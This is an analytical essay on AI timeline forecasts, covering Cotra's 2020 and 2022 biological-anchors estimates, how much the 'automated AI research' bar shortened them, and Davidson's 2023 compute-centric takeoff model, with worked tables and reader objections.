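Cotra described automated AI research as a lower bar for transformative AI. But an AI that speeds up research inside a few companies has not yet transformed the world economy. Automated research is a cause of that transformation, so a forecast that uses the lower bar still has to estimate how long the transformation will take.

The remaining time has at least two parts. First, the automated researchers have to develop AI that can do science and most other work, a step that shrinks from ten years to one in Cotra's example. Then that AI has to change the world, which the example doesn't cover. There is also a delay at the beginning, because somebody still has to build the model and get it working after the training run becomes affordable.

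Cotra seems to have had a short interval in mind, at least for the first part. She wrote that AI with limited creativity might do a great deal of useful AI safety work in the few months or year before other systems became capable of taking over the world, though she was not sure how realistic this was. In a later discussion of her forecasts, one participant compared transformative AI, as the 2020 report defined it, with a milestone at which AI makes progress ten times faster. They thought that using the 2020 definition, which is more demanding, added about two years to their median, although the median time between the two milestones was less than two years. These figures are consistent because a delay that is usually short but occasionally very long can push back the median final date by more than the median delay.

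Regulation is one reason it is harder to estimate how long AI will take to change the world. One reader of the 2022 update argued that a transformative AI would have to make many decisions that managers now make, and that governments might not allow it. Governments restricted nuclear power and human cloning, which could also have changed people's lives. The reader added that chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for states to control. If regulation delayed the technology by 20 years, a forecast that left it out would look badly wrong. Governments could also restrict AI research, but a company needs far less public permission to use AI on its own code than to run hospitals with it.

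Testing may also cause delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra discusses computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers have to run products such as self-driving cars under real conditions to find out how they fail. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects for faulty products. Much of AI research avoids this limit because its experiments run on computers. The applications that would make AI transformative often need real-world testing, so the limit applies mostly after researchers have automated their own work.

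Cotra later came to see this stage as a main source of disagreement about AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she discussed how differently people judge the chance that AGI would speed up science, technology and the building of physical infrastructure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. She also thought the term had become watered down as it grew popular. Two people could therefore agree on the year AI automates AI research and still expect very different things in the decade that follows.

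### Whether automated search finds only small improvements

One reader agreed with Cotra's capability forecast but not that it would lead to an explosive feedback loop. The reader accepted that machine learning offers a well-defined set of things to try, and that an AI with expert programming skills could make substantial progress by trying them, but thought this covered only easy improvements, the small tweaks to architectures, loss functions and training rules. To automate science, in the reader's view, the AI developers would need either efficiency gains of a factor of ten or more, enough to make training on longer horizons feasible, or a learning method much more efficient than existing ones. The reader saw no evidence that small tweaks would add up to the efficiency gains, and thought that the search for a new learning method was much less well defined and more like research in other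 sciences.

If each small improvement cuts the compute requirement by 5%, 45 of them together cut it tenfold. The short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 3,000, which is about 156 such improvements. That is a lot for a human team but not obviously for a very large number of AI workers. The harder condition is that the improvements have to be independent, because two tweaks that remove the same inefficiency do not save 5% each.

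The objection also affects Cotra's tenfold example. If automated search found a single tenfold saving in compute and then nothing more, the large speed-up would fade quickly, and the AI scientist would arrive about two and a half years earlier under the 2020 assumptions, compared with nine years earlier in the example.

In earlier work on automated machine learning (AutoML), in which programs search for good designs, people did much of the work by choosing where the programs searched. According to *AutoML-Zero* (2020), researchers had usually built search spaces dense with good solutions, so sophisticated search methods were often only slightly better than picking designs at random.

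*AutoML-Zero* searched a far more general space, in which the program had to build whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Even for a trivial task, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10^12. The software tested 10,000 candidates per second on each processor core, so a single core would take about three years to test 10^12 of them. Random search did not get far enough, so *AutoML-Zero* added other techniques, including small stand-in tasks on which candidates could be tested more quickly.

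This is good evidence against blind search as a way to find a new learning method. It is weaker evidence against search by an AI that has read the research literature and can guess which candidates are worth testing. If one in a thousand of its guesses is good, instead of one in a trillion, search becomes easy. But making good guesses is a large part of what a human researcher does, so the reply assumes the AI has much of the ability the reader doubted it would have.

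### Whether AI research needs general intelligence first

Some people who expect AI soon think that researchers will stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" and that AI will then suddenly become much more general. Cotra listed this among the claims she did not accept. One reader was surprised, because the ability to automate AI development, which makes many other abilities much easier to get, seemed a central example of such a core.

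Cotra disagreed. She said the coding models of 2022 could help a little with some parts of a machine learning researcher's work, and she expected later models to take over more parts, and more complex ones. She thought this could happen quickly, but not as a sudden jump after a period of little apparent progress. Another reader drew a related distinction between finding a new core of intelligence and gradually improving known ones.

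Her reply addresses whether automation will be sudden, but not whether AI research is easier to automate than science in general, which matters more for her forecast. If good AI research requires the same general abilities as good chemistry or economics, then an AI researcher needs a model about as large as an AI scientist does, and the saving in compute disappears.

Gradual automation still gives a partial answer. Suppose a tenth of the work in AI research needs full general intelligence, and AI takes over the rest much sooner. By the formula for shared work, progress could then be up to ten times faster. If a third of the work needs general intelligence, the limit is three times, and ten years of human work on an AI scientist could shrink to a little over three. General intelligence would then arrive sooner because AI had automated everything else. If more than half of the work needs general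 intelligence, the speed-up stays below two times, the wait stays above five years, and the lower bar loses about half or more of its effect on the date.

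## How much of the ten-year shift of 2022 came from the lower bar

In her post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gave seven reasons for bringing her median forward by ten years, and the lower bar was the first. Her dates for other probabilities moved by different amounts.

| | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of TAI | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 years earlier |
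| 15% chance | 2036 | 2030 | 6 years earlier |
| 50% chance (the median) | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| 60% chance | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 years earlier |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 20 points higher |
| Time from 10% to 60% | about 32 years | about 24 years | 8 years shorter |

The ten-year shift therefore applies only to the median. The probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds. Cotra took this to mean that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. The odds of TAI by 2050 rose only 1.5-fold.

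Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the news on another forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader there asked for a title that also gave the 15% chance of TAI by 2030, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

### Seven reasons, none with a number of years

Cotra listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance:

1. Automating most of the work in machine learning research and engineering is enough to transform the world.
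2. The first transformative models probably do not need to learn new skills efficiently, so training on short horizons looks more plausible.
3. The training requirement may be close to that of a language model scaled up to the size of a brain, the "GPT-N" anchor.
4. Research progress responds to investment, and investment in AI is likely to grow faster than its past trend.
5. Deep learning kept improving with scale for two more years and did not hit a wall.
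6. Scores on some benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) rose notably faster than forecasters had predicted.
7. Her 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low.

The second and third reasons depend heavily on the first. Once a transformative model only had to speed up AI development, Cotra thought short horizons were more likely and gave the GPT-N anchor significant weight. The other four reasons would bring forward the expected date for any target, including the virtual remote worker of 2020.

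Cotra's fourth reason was a change in how she modeled research progress. In 2020 she assumed that algorithms and hardware would keep improving at a fixed rate. By 2022 she thought it better to ask how much progress each unit of research effort produces and how much effort there will be. Profitable AI products would attract more money for research, and AI systems that were not yet transformative could do parts of the research themselves, adding more effort than companies could get by hiring. She credited Carl Shulman with the point and Tom Davidson with working it out. Davidson published a full model of it in 2023.

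Continued scaling was a modest reason for the shift, since her 2020 forecast already gave an 80% chance that the methods of that year would work if scaled up far enough. But even a small rise in that figure matters. If she had raised it to, say, 85%, every probability the model gave for dates before about 2050 would have risen by about a sixteenth of its value. The chance by 2050 would have gone from 47% to 50%, moving the median from 2052 to 2050.

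Cotra was unsure how much weight to give the benchmark results, because her method had never predicted what models could do in the next year or two. One reader attributed the fastest gains, on a test of competition mathematics and a broad test of academic knowledge, to fairly simple techniques combined with enormous amounts of compute. If so, the gains are evidence that scaling works, but weak evidence of how fast researchers come up with ideas.

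Of the reasons for the shift, only the price correction comes with a calculation. Cotra had based her estimate on Nvidia's 2018 V100 chip, and its successor did two to three times as much work per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used. And developers had learned to get about half of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with the third she had assumed. Multiplying these three corrections, taken as 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, gives 9.4. She left the later rate of improvement unchanged.

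Cotra also gave reasons for longer timelines, though she considered them much weaker. The Chinchilla result implied that a brain-sized model needs more training data than she had assumed. People had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected, although one reader attributed this to large companies' fear of releasing a model that would embarrass them. A stock market fall had hit technology companies hard, and she now thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was slightly less likely.

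She did not put a number of years on any of these reasons, for or against, so any split of the ten years is someone else's estimate.

### Turning saved compute into years

In her framework, cutting the training requirement brings the date forward by a number of years roughly equal to the orders of magnitude saved, divided by the orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year.

Under the 2020 assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor, hardware prices and spending each add about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.15, for a total of about 0.4. Later estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) cites an Epoch estimate that the compute requirement halves every 0.75 years. Astral Codex Ten puts the improvement at 200% a year, compared with about 30% in Cotra's model. Either figure raises the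 total to about 0.7.

The table applies both rates. The row for a smaller model is only an illustration, because Cotra gave no figure for its size.

| Change | Orders of magnitude saved | Years at 0.4 a year | Years at 0.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon cut from about three hours to one second | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Horizon cut from 32 seconds to one second | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Model a tenth of the size | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
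| Correction to FLOP per dollar | 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla data needs, brain-sized model | −1.1 | −3 | −1.6 |

The Chinchilla row uses one reader's figure of about 30 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 3e14 parameters needs about 9e15 tokens, 14 times what the 2020 formula gives. By this estimate, the extra data roughly cancels the price correction.

The 0.7 column needs a caveat, because Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor reaches that cap in about 2040, five years before a large enough run becomes affordable, so faster algorithmic progress would not change its date of 2045. One reader asked Cotra whether she still used her old rate when newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year. A new rate would have changed this anchor little unless she had also raised the cap.

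The conversion also depends on how fast the forecaster expects compute to grow. Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years for both. Only 31 or 32 of them answered each relevant question. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, kept her training requirements, and got a median date of about 2090.

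At the superforecasters' rates, effective compute grows by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year while algorithms are improving and by 0.1 afterwards. Cutting the horizon from hours to one second would then bring the forecast forward by at least 13 years, and perhaps 40. The lower bar should therefore matter most to people who think compute will grow slowly. But these superforecasters would probably not have accepted the rest of the model. They gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%, even though their definition of TAI, a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, was easier to meet than Cotra's tenfold increase in growth. Their estimate of $35 million for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was already too low when Hadshar wrote in mid-2023.

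### Why the years do not add up

Adding the rows of the table would overstate the total, because the horizon cut from three hours to one second includes the cut from 32 seconds to one second.

Shortening the horizon by any amount also leaves a quarter of Cotra's probability unchanged, because the lifetime and evolution anchors and the 10% she kept in reserve do not depend on it.

The effect of changing an anchor also depends on where it sits relative to the median. In the simplified calculation, replacing the short-horizon anchor, which has 20% of the weight in Cotra's report, with the GPT-N anchor moves that weight from about 2037 to about 2032. The median does not change, because that weight already came before it, but the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rises by 20 points, as much as Cotra added for all her reasons together. Her actual anchors are wide distributions, so the real effects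 are less clear-cut, but the GPT-N anchor probably raised the chance of early dates much more than it moved the median.

The medium-horizon anchor is the most relevant to the ten-year shift because it holds 30% of the weight and contains the median. Moving it from 2045 to 2035 takes a saving of about 1,600-fold, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. The price correction supplies one order of magnitude. Shortening the horizon from nine hours to about three minutes could supply the other 2.2, and that is well within what Cotra had come to consider plausible.

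By this estimate, the lower bar and the resulting short horizons account for at most about seven of the ten years. If the extra data required under Chinchilla scaling cancels the price correction, they could account for all ten. Investment, continued scaling and the benchmark results would each lower these figures.

Cotra's ranking gives a rough minimum for the lower bar's share. If the top three of her seven reasons are the most important, together they account for at least three sevenths of the shift, or a little over four years. This assumes the effects add up, and she called the order rough. But the lower bar probably accounts for more than half of the shift, because the horizon is the only input on her list that can change the requirement by a factor of thousands. A forecaster who kept the 2020 target and accepted everything else would have moved the median by about three to five years.

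### The uneven yearly chances

Readers of the update noticed that the new probabilities rise in an odd pattern. Spreading each increase evenly over its period, which Cotra said did not match her actual views, gives these yearly chances:

| Period | Probability added | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 points |
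| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 points |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 point |

The forecast chance per year halves after 2026, then nearly triples. One reader thought the dip was unjustified and suggested 5% by 2026 instead of 10%. Another would have kept the 10% but moved its date to 2027 or 2028. A third thought a bump before 2026 could make sense if compute growth was about to reach its limits. The 2026 figure seems to have been the least carefully considered.

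The fall in yearly probability after 2040 is harder to dismiss because it affects the median. If TAI has not arrived by 2040, Cotra's numbers imply only a 20% chance that it arrives in the following ten years. One reader would have put that chance much higher. The yearly probability in the 2020 forecast also fell, from about 2.5 percentage points between 2036 and 2050 to 0.7 between 2050 and 2064, so the lower bar did not cause the fall.

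Cotra replied that it may be correct for the yearly chance of TAI to be high for a short period and then low for a long one. Spending on training was rising quickly in 2022 because it had started from a low level. If the boom did not produce TAI, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training by the 2040s or 2050s and would struggle to keep raising the amount. The probability of TAI would then grow more slowly, as spending did. She added that if most of the models behind her forecast were wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would climb very slowly from 60% to 75%.

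The reader agreed that spending would slow at some point, but thought Cotra's numbers made sense only if it slowed at almost exactly 2040. Someone unsure of the year should spread the slowdown over many years, which gives a smoother curve. Her 2020 assumptions give some support for a drop around 2040, when algorithmic gains for the medium-horizon anchor run out and growth in effective compute falls from 0.4 to 0.24 orders of magnitude a year. But that growth falls by only about 40%, while her yearly chance falls by almost three quarters.

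### Biases in both directions

When Cotra released the *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she warned that its numbers were still in flux, and she expected her 2022 numbers to be just as volatile.

She named one bias that may have kept her from changing her forecast enough. A large change of mind makes people doubt that the original view was reasonable, so there is a social reward for changing slowly and hoping the old view turns out to be right.

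She listed more biases on the other side. Most of her friends and colleagues took short timelines for granted, and many of them had built careers on the risks of AI. Her career choices looked better under the new dates than under the old ones. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, even though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said they were too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been, and that she spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI develops quickly.

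These biases are most directly relevant to the lower bar. Cotra credited discussions with Shulman and Christiano for her first reason, and with Shulman and Kokotajlo for her second. All three worked on AI risk, and Kokotajlo's median was already about 2029. Her argument could still be right, but people who doubted that automated research would speed up AI progress had much less chance to shape it, and made their case in the comments after she had published.

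## 2023: a compute model in which AI speeds up its own research

In 2022 Cotra expected AI to speed up progress in the field many times over once it did most AI research, but she did not calculate how soon that would happen or how far it would bring dates forward. Her colleague Tom Davidson calculated both in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept her method of comparing a training requirement with the compute a developer can afford, and added AI systems that do part of the research while that compute is still growing. He called the result the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch programmed it and put it on a web page where anyone can change the inputs.

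Davidson mainly wanted to estimate takeoff speed, which he defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The same calculation also produced a date for AGI.

### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. For a plumber, this includes deciding how to fix a leak but not turning the wrench. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit AI into the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run a copy of the AI in place of each person doing the task.

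He admitted that starting at 20% was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers earned about half of it, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

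The model moves forward in small steps of time. Each step has the same four parts:

1. Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run, which is software (the efficiency of the algorithms) × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.
2. Read off the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do with that much effective compute.
3. Work out how much research and other output people and AI now produce together.
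4. Raise software, FLOP per dollar and spending by the resulting amounts, and start again.

In the best-guess case, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and 100% at 1e36, measured relative to 2020 algorithms. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson got the higher figure by adding one order of magnitude to Cotra's median of 1e35 for transformative AI, because an AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to build.

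The factor between the two figures is the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he found anything from one to eight plausible. If the gap is close to zero, AI cannot help much with research until it can do everything else too, whereas if it is eight orders of magnitude, AI can contribute for many years before anyone could afford to train AGI.

### The evidence for the gap

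Nobody can measure the gap, so Davidson collected indirect evidence. The table shows the gap size he inferred from each kind of evidence and the weight out of five he gave that evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Evidence | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some fields need far more training compute than others | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Gains from more compute within one field | About 5 | 3 |
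| Difference between short and long horizons | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

He also reasoned that the gap could not exceed about 11.5 orders of magnitude, because the largest training run at the time took about 3e24 FLOP. It was probably much smaller, because AI was still far from doing 20% of tasks. The value of AI products was doubling roughly every two years, and training runs were growing tenfold in the same time. If existing systems could do 1% of tasks, which was more than their sales suggested, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings and therefore a run of over 3e28 FLOP. The gap between that run and 1e36 FLOP would be at most 7.5 orders of magnitude.

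He based the estimate from language models on his impression of using them. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that kind, or about five orders of magnitude, would take AI from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. An extrapolation of language-model test scores suggested that AI would likely pass some tests with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. He expected a wider gap for paid work because it is more varied than those tests.

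Data on human brain size suggest a smaller gap. In the studies that Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* draws on, a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold larger brain is about 24 successive 10% increases, or about 110 points, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times the size needs about 100 times the training compute, so the estimated gap is two orders of magnitude. Davidson knew this was a large extrapolation, because the data cover only the ordinary range of human brains.

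The brain comparisons also treat intelligence as a single scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI has large advantages where it can learn from many examples, where memory helps, or where answers are easy to check, and much smaller ones elsewhere. It may therefore automate a fifth of all work with methods that fall far short of what the rest requires. This is the best argument for a wide gap between automating a fifth of work and automating all of it, and it resembles Cotra's reasons for expecting AI to master programming early.

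The difficulty of automating part of a job has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. Somebody still has to produce the plan, and the company may find it easier to leave the whole job to a person. Davidson illustrated this with an example of 100 small tasks. Every job needs 90 of them, and partial automation becomes practical only when AI can do 80 of the 90. AI then makes little difference to any job for a long time, and almost all jobs become automatable together.

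His estimate of the gap also depends on the training requirement. If the requirement were 1e30, he would have guessed a gap of two to three orders of magnitude, because that leaves little room above the systems of 2022. If it were 1e38 or more, he would have guessed five or six, because a requirement that high probably means that some tasks need very long training horizons and others do not.

### What automating part of the work does

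For the effect of AI on research, Davidson used a standard formula from the economics of automation. Let x be the share of tasks that AI has taken over:

Output = [(1 − x) × h^ρ + x × a^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here h is the amount of human work on each task that people still do, and a is the amount of AI work on each automated task. ρ (rho) describes how much extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The more negative ρ is, the more the slowest tasks hold back everything else.

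Before automation, h and output are both 1. Once AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and h rises to 1/(1 − x). If AI does that same amount on each of its tasks, output also rises to 1/(1 − x), the same formula as for shared work in Cotra's argument. If AI does an unlimited amount, the second term disappears for any negative ρ, and output rises to 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

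| Share of tasks automated | Least gain, 1/(1 − x) | Greatest gain, 1/(1 − x)^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

With half the tasks automated, output can rise up to four times beyond the doubling because AI can do far more work on its half. For instance, it can write and test a hundred versions of a program where a person would have written one. The tasks that still need people limit further gains.

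Where the gain falls in the range depends on how many copies of the AI people run. Davidson expected many copies, with software research using up to about 20% of the world's computing power. The result is also very sensitive to ρ, which he based on evidence about the wider economy that he considered only weakly relevant. With ρ at −1, the exponent falls to 2, and automating 75% of tasks raises output at most 16-fold instead of 64-fold.

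The formula applies both to the economy and to the amount of research done in a year. More research brings proportionally more progress only for a short time, because the faster people and AI work, the sooner they use up the easier discoveries.

### Money, chips and harder ideas

Davidson replaced Cotra's fixed rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware with rates that depend on research. He used a semi-endogenous growth model from economics, in which each improvement takes more research than the last, and fitted it to past data. He estimated that doubling cumulative spending on hardware research gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and that doubling cumulative spending on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

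The model therefore needs a forecast of research spending. Davidson assumed that companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI at a particular moment, when it can readily automate 6% of tasks. By his figures that is work worth about $3 trillion a year. Money then flows in faster:

- Spending on hardware research, growing at about 4% a year before, grows at about 17%.
- Spending on software research goes from about 20% growth a year to 25%.
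- The share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a ceiling.
- Total spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, a pace he based on the past growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

FLOP per dollar doubles only about every three years at first, because total past spending grows slowly even after yearly spending speeds up. Most of the total is earlier spending, so its annual growth takes about eight years to pass 10%. Each doubling of the total yields five doublings of FLOP per dollar, so at 17% annual growth FLOP per dollar would double about every ten months. Spending on software research was already growing quickly before the wake-up. At 25% annual growth, and with each doubling of spending yielding 1.25 doublings of software, software doubles every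 2.2 years.

The figure of 1.25 is shaky. Davidson based it on a rough estimate of past spending and on the assumption that software had been doubling every two and a half years. He deliberately chose that slow pace, following Cotra, although most measurements in particular fields showed doublings every one to two years. A faster pace would have moved his AGI forecast two to five years earlier.

If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when the figure is above one and slows down when it is below one. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. If each doubling of total research gives 1.25 doublings of software, each doubling of research takes about 16% less time than the one before, whereas at 0.8 it takes about 15% longer. Davidson thought that self-sustaining acceleration, which he called a software-only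 singularity, was more likely than not once AI can do all the research.

That calculation leaves out the physical side of research. In the full model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of the work, and neither people nor AI can replace them. With unlimited AGIs but no additional equipment, hardware research would go about 100 times faster, and economic output would rise only four to six times. Davidson called these limits a wild guess. In software research, the computing power for experiments is the equivalent of equipment, because even an AI that could think of a million changes to a training method would need chips to test them. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure how much this limits software research, with conflicting results.

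### Eight years, twelve, five and three

At the growth rates Cotra assumed in 2020, effective compute takes 11 to 15 years to grow 10,000-fold, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson then changed the assumptions in stages.

He began with a toy model in which investment rises as it does after the wake-up but nobody uses AI for research. Giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap. Better software, cheaper compute and more total spending cover the other three at about 0.4 a year, which takes about eight years. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the bigger share of chips would cover half of it, and the wait would be two to three years.

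The full model adds limits on what human investment can achieve. New chip designs take time to reach the factories, and each year's production adds only part of the total stock of chips. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles their output, because some of them repeat one another's work. These limits lengthen the wait to about 12 years. When the model also lets AI do research and enlarge the economy that pays for training runs, the wait falls to about five years.

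A simple calculation shows how a saving of that size could arise. Suppose each order of magnitude takes three years without help from AI, the share x of automated tasks rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude, and everything speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − x), the smallest gain possible under the formula.

| Effective compute | Tasks AI can do | Years without AI's help | Years with it |
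|---|---|---|---|
| 1e32 to 1e33 | 20% to 40% | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1e33 to 1e34 | 40% to 60% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1e34 to 1e35 | 60% to 80% | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1e35 to 1e36 | 80% to 100% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 12 | 4.8 |

The match with Davidson's five years is partly luck. The calculation ignores the growing difficulty of research, which would lengthen the wait, and the extra work that many copies of an AI can do, which would shorten it. But the pattern is the same as in his model. The ability of AI rises smoothly, and there is no point at which research suddenly becomes automatic, yet help from AI saves less than a year on the first order of magnitude and nearly three years on the last.

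In Davidson's model, part of the benefit would come before AI brought the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's example, because people would already be working faster. When AI automates "most" of AI research also matters less, because AI that does 20% or 40% of it would speed up the work too.

In the final stage, Davidson accounted for uncertainty about the inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The program discarded any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This mostly removed cases with a wide gap and a low training requirement, and the median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortened the median wait to about four years. Some draws also made research much easier to automate than other work, which reduced the median wait to 2.9 years.

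The range around that median is wide. In a tenth of the simulations the wait is less than ten months, and in another tenth it is more than 12 years. The shortest waits come mostly from a narrow gap combined with plenty of room to add chips to a single training run. After allowing for delays and for sudden jumps that the model cannot represent, Davidson kept the median at three years but widened the range to a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

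### Why the wait is longer for AI research

Davidson also estimated the time from automating 20% of hardware and software research tasks to automating all of them. The median is 4.3 years, longer than the 2.9 years for the whole economy. This seems at first to contradict the idea that AI research is easier to automate.

The two periods differ in length because they start at different times. Davidson gave an example in which AI can already automate 40% of research tasks when it can automate 20% of tasks in the economy. In the simple calculation above, this means that automating research takes one order of magnitude less compute. AI then reaches 20% of research tasks at 1e31 and all of them at 1e35, which takes 4.8 years. The period for the whole economy starts at 1e32, after the slowest 2.1 years have passed. It ends at 1e36, but the step from 1e35 to 1e36 takes very little time because research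 is fully automated by then, so the total is about 2.7 years.

The longer wait therefore suggests that automated research comes first. It also means that the 2.9 years understate the warning people would get by watching AI research, where the first signs would appear earlier. Davidson's own median for the research tasks was five years.

In the median simulation, software doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away and every 1.2 years when it is two years away. With one year left, software doubles in about ten weeks and world output in about eight months. Davidson warned that the output figures are too high because the model leaves out the delays companies face in putting AI to use. He expected less than a year to pass between AGI and AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

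### Why the median moved from 2053 to 2043

In the simulations, the median year in which AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043. Davidson put the corresponding date in Cotra's 2020 model at 2053. Both models use the same distribution of training requirements, so none of the ten-year difference comes from a lower estimate of what it takes to train AGI. The simulations give a 10% chance by 2029 or 2030 and an 80% chance by 2070.

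Davidson estimated that help from AI before AGI arrives, in research and in the wider economy, brings the date forward by about six years, and that larger training budgets bring it forward by about two. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would grow by only 3% a year after it reached about $200 billion, while Davidson assumed it would keep doubling every three years up to about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion.

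The third cause is runtime compute, the computing power used to run an AI after training. By Davidson's assumptions, an AGI needs 1e36 FLOP to train and 1e16 FLOP per second to run. Chips that can finish that training run in about four months perform 1e29 FLOP per second, enough to run ten trillion copies. Developers can use this runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI had found that letting a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that this kind of extra thinking time could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude and bring full automation forward by about five years.

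The three effects add up to more than ten years, but they overlap, and other parts of the model push the date later. The runtime effect comes closest to lowering the training requirement, since developers can automate everything without training a model that counts as AGI on its own. Even so, Cotra's estimate of the training such a model would need is unchanged.

Davidson's best-guess comparisons give dates for transformative AI under Cotra's assumptions but for full automation under his own. Full automation is a higher bar, so the table slightly understates the difference the assumptions make.

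| Training requirement for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's 2020 model | Full Takeoff Model | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

The last column is the difference between the two dates. Davidson's own table gives eight years for the 1e39 requirement, which does not match the dates beside it.

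With the requirement held fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI that can help with research becomes affordable sooner. It also makes takeoff slower, because more compute lies between the first useful systems and AGI. In the table, raising the requirement a million-fold delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's model but by 12 in Davidson's, because Davidson pairs a high requirement with a wider gap, which lets AI do more of the work before AGI arrives. He concluded that AGI will probably arrive before 2060 unless the requirement is very high and the gap is narrow.

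The training requirement still affects the date more than any other factor. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 1e36 to about 1e31, the median date for full automation fell from 2043 to 2034, and the time from 20% to 100% automation shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### Does the model only repeat what people already believed?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Cotra's forecast a year earlier, found the model persuasive on takeoff speed but was suspicious of its date. He argued that forecasters who get an absurd answer tend to reconsider their inputs until the answer looks sensible, and 2043 was close to what many people interested in AI already expected. He trusted the three-year takeoff more because hardly anyone already had a view on that number and it sounded strange.

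Alexander also noticed that Cotra had moved her median to 2040, partly because of Davidson's work. Davidson's model starts from her forecast and adds a reason for earlier dates, so it should have given an earlier date than hers, but it gave a later one. This is probably because Davidson used her training requirements from 2020, and she had since come to favour lower ones.

However, using her newer requirements for AGI in his model would count the same argument twice. She had lowered them largely because a model that only automates AI research needs less compute, and Davidson's gap already allows for AI that helps with research long before it can do everything. The AGI requirement in his model should include only the reductions that also apply to AI able to do every cognitive task.

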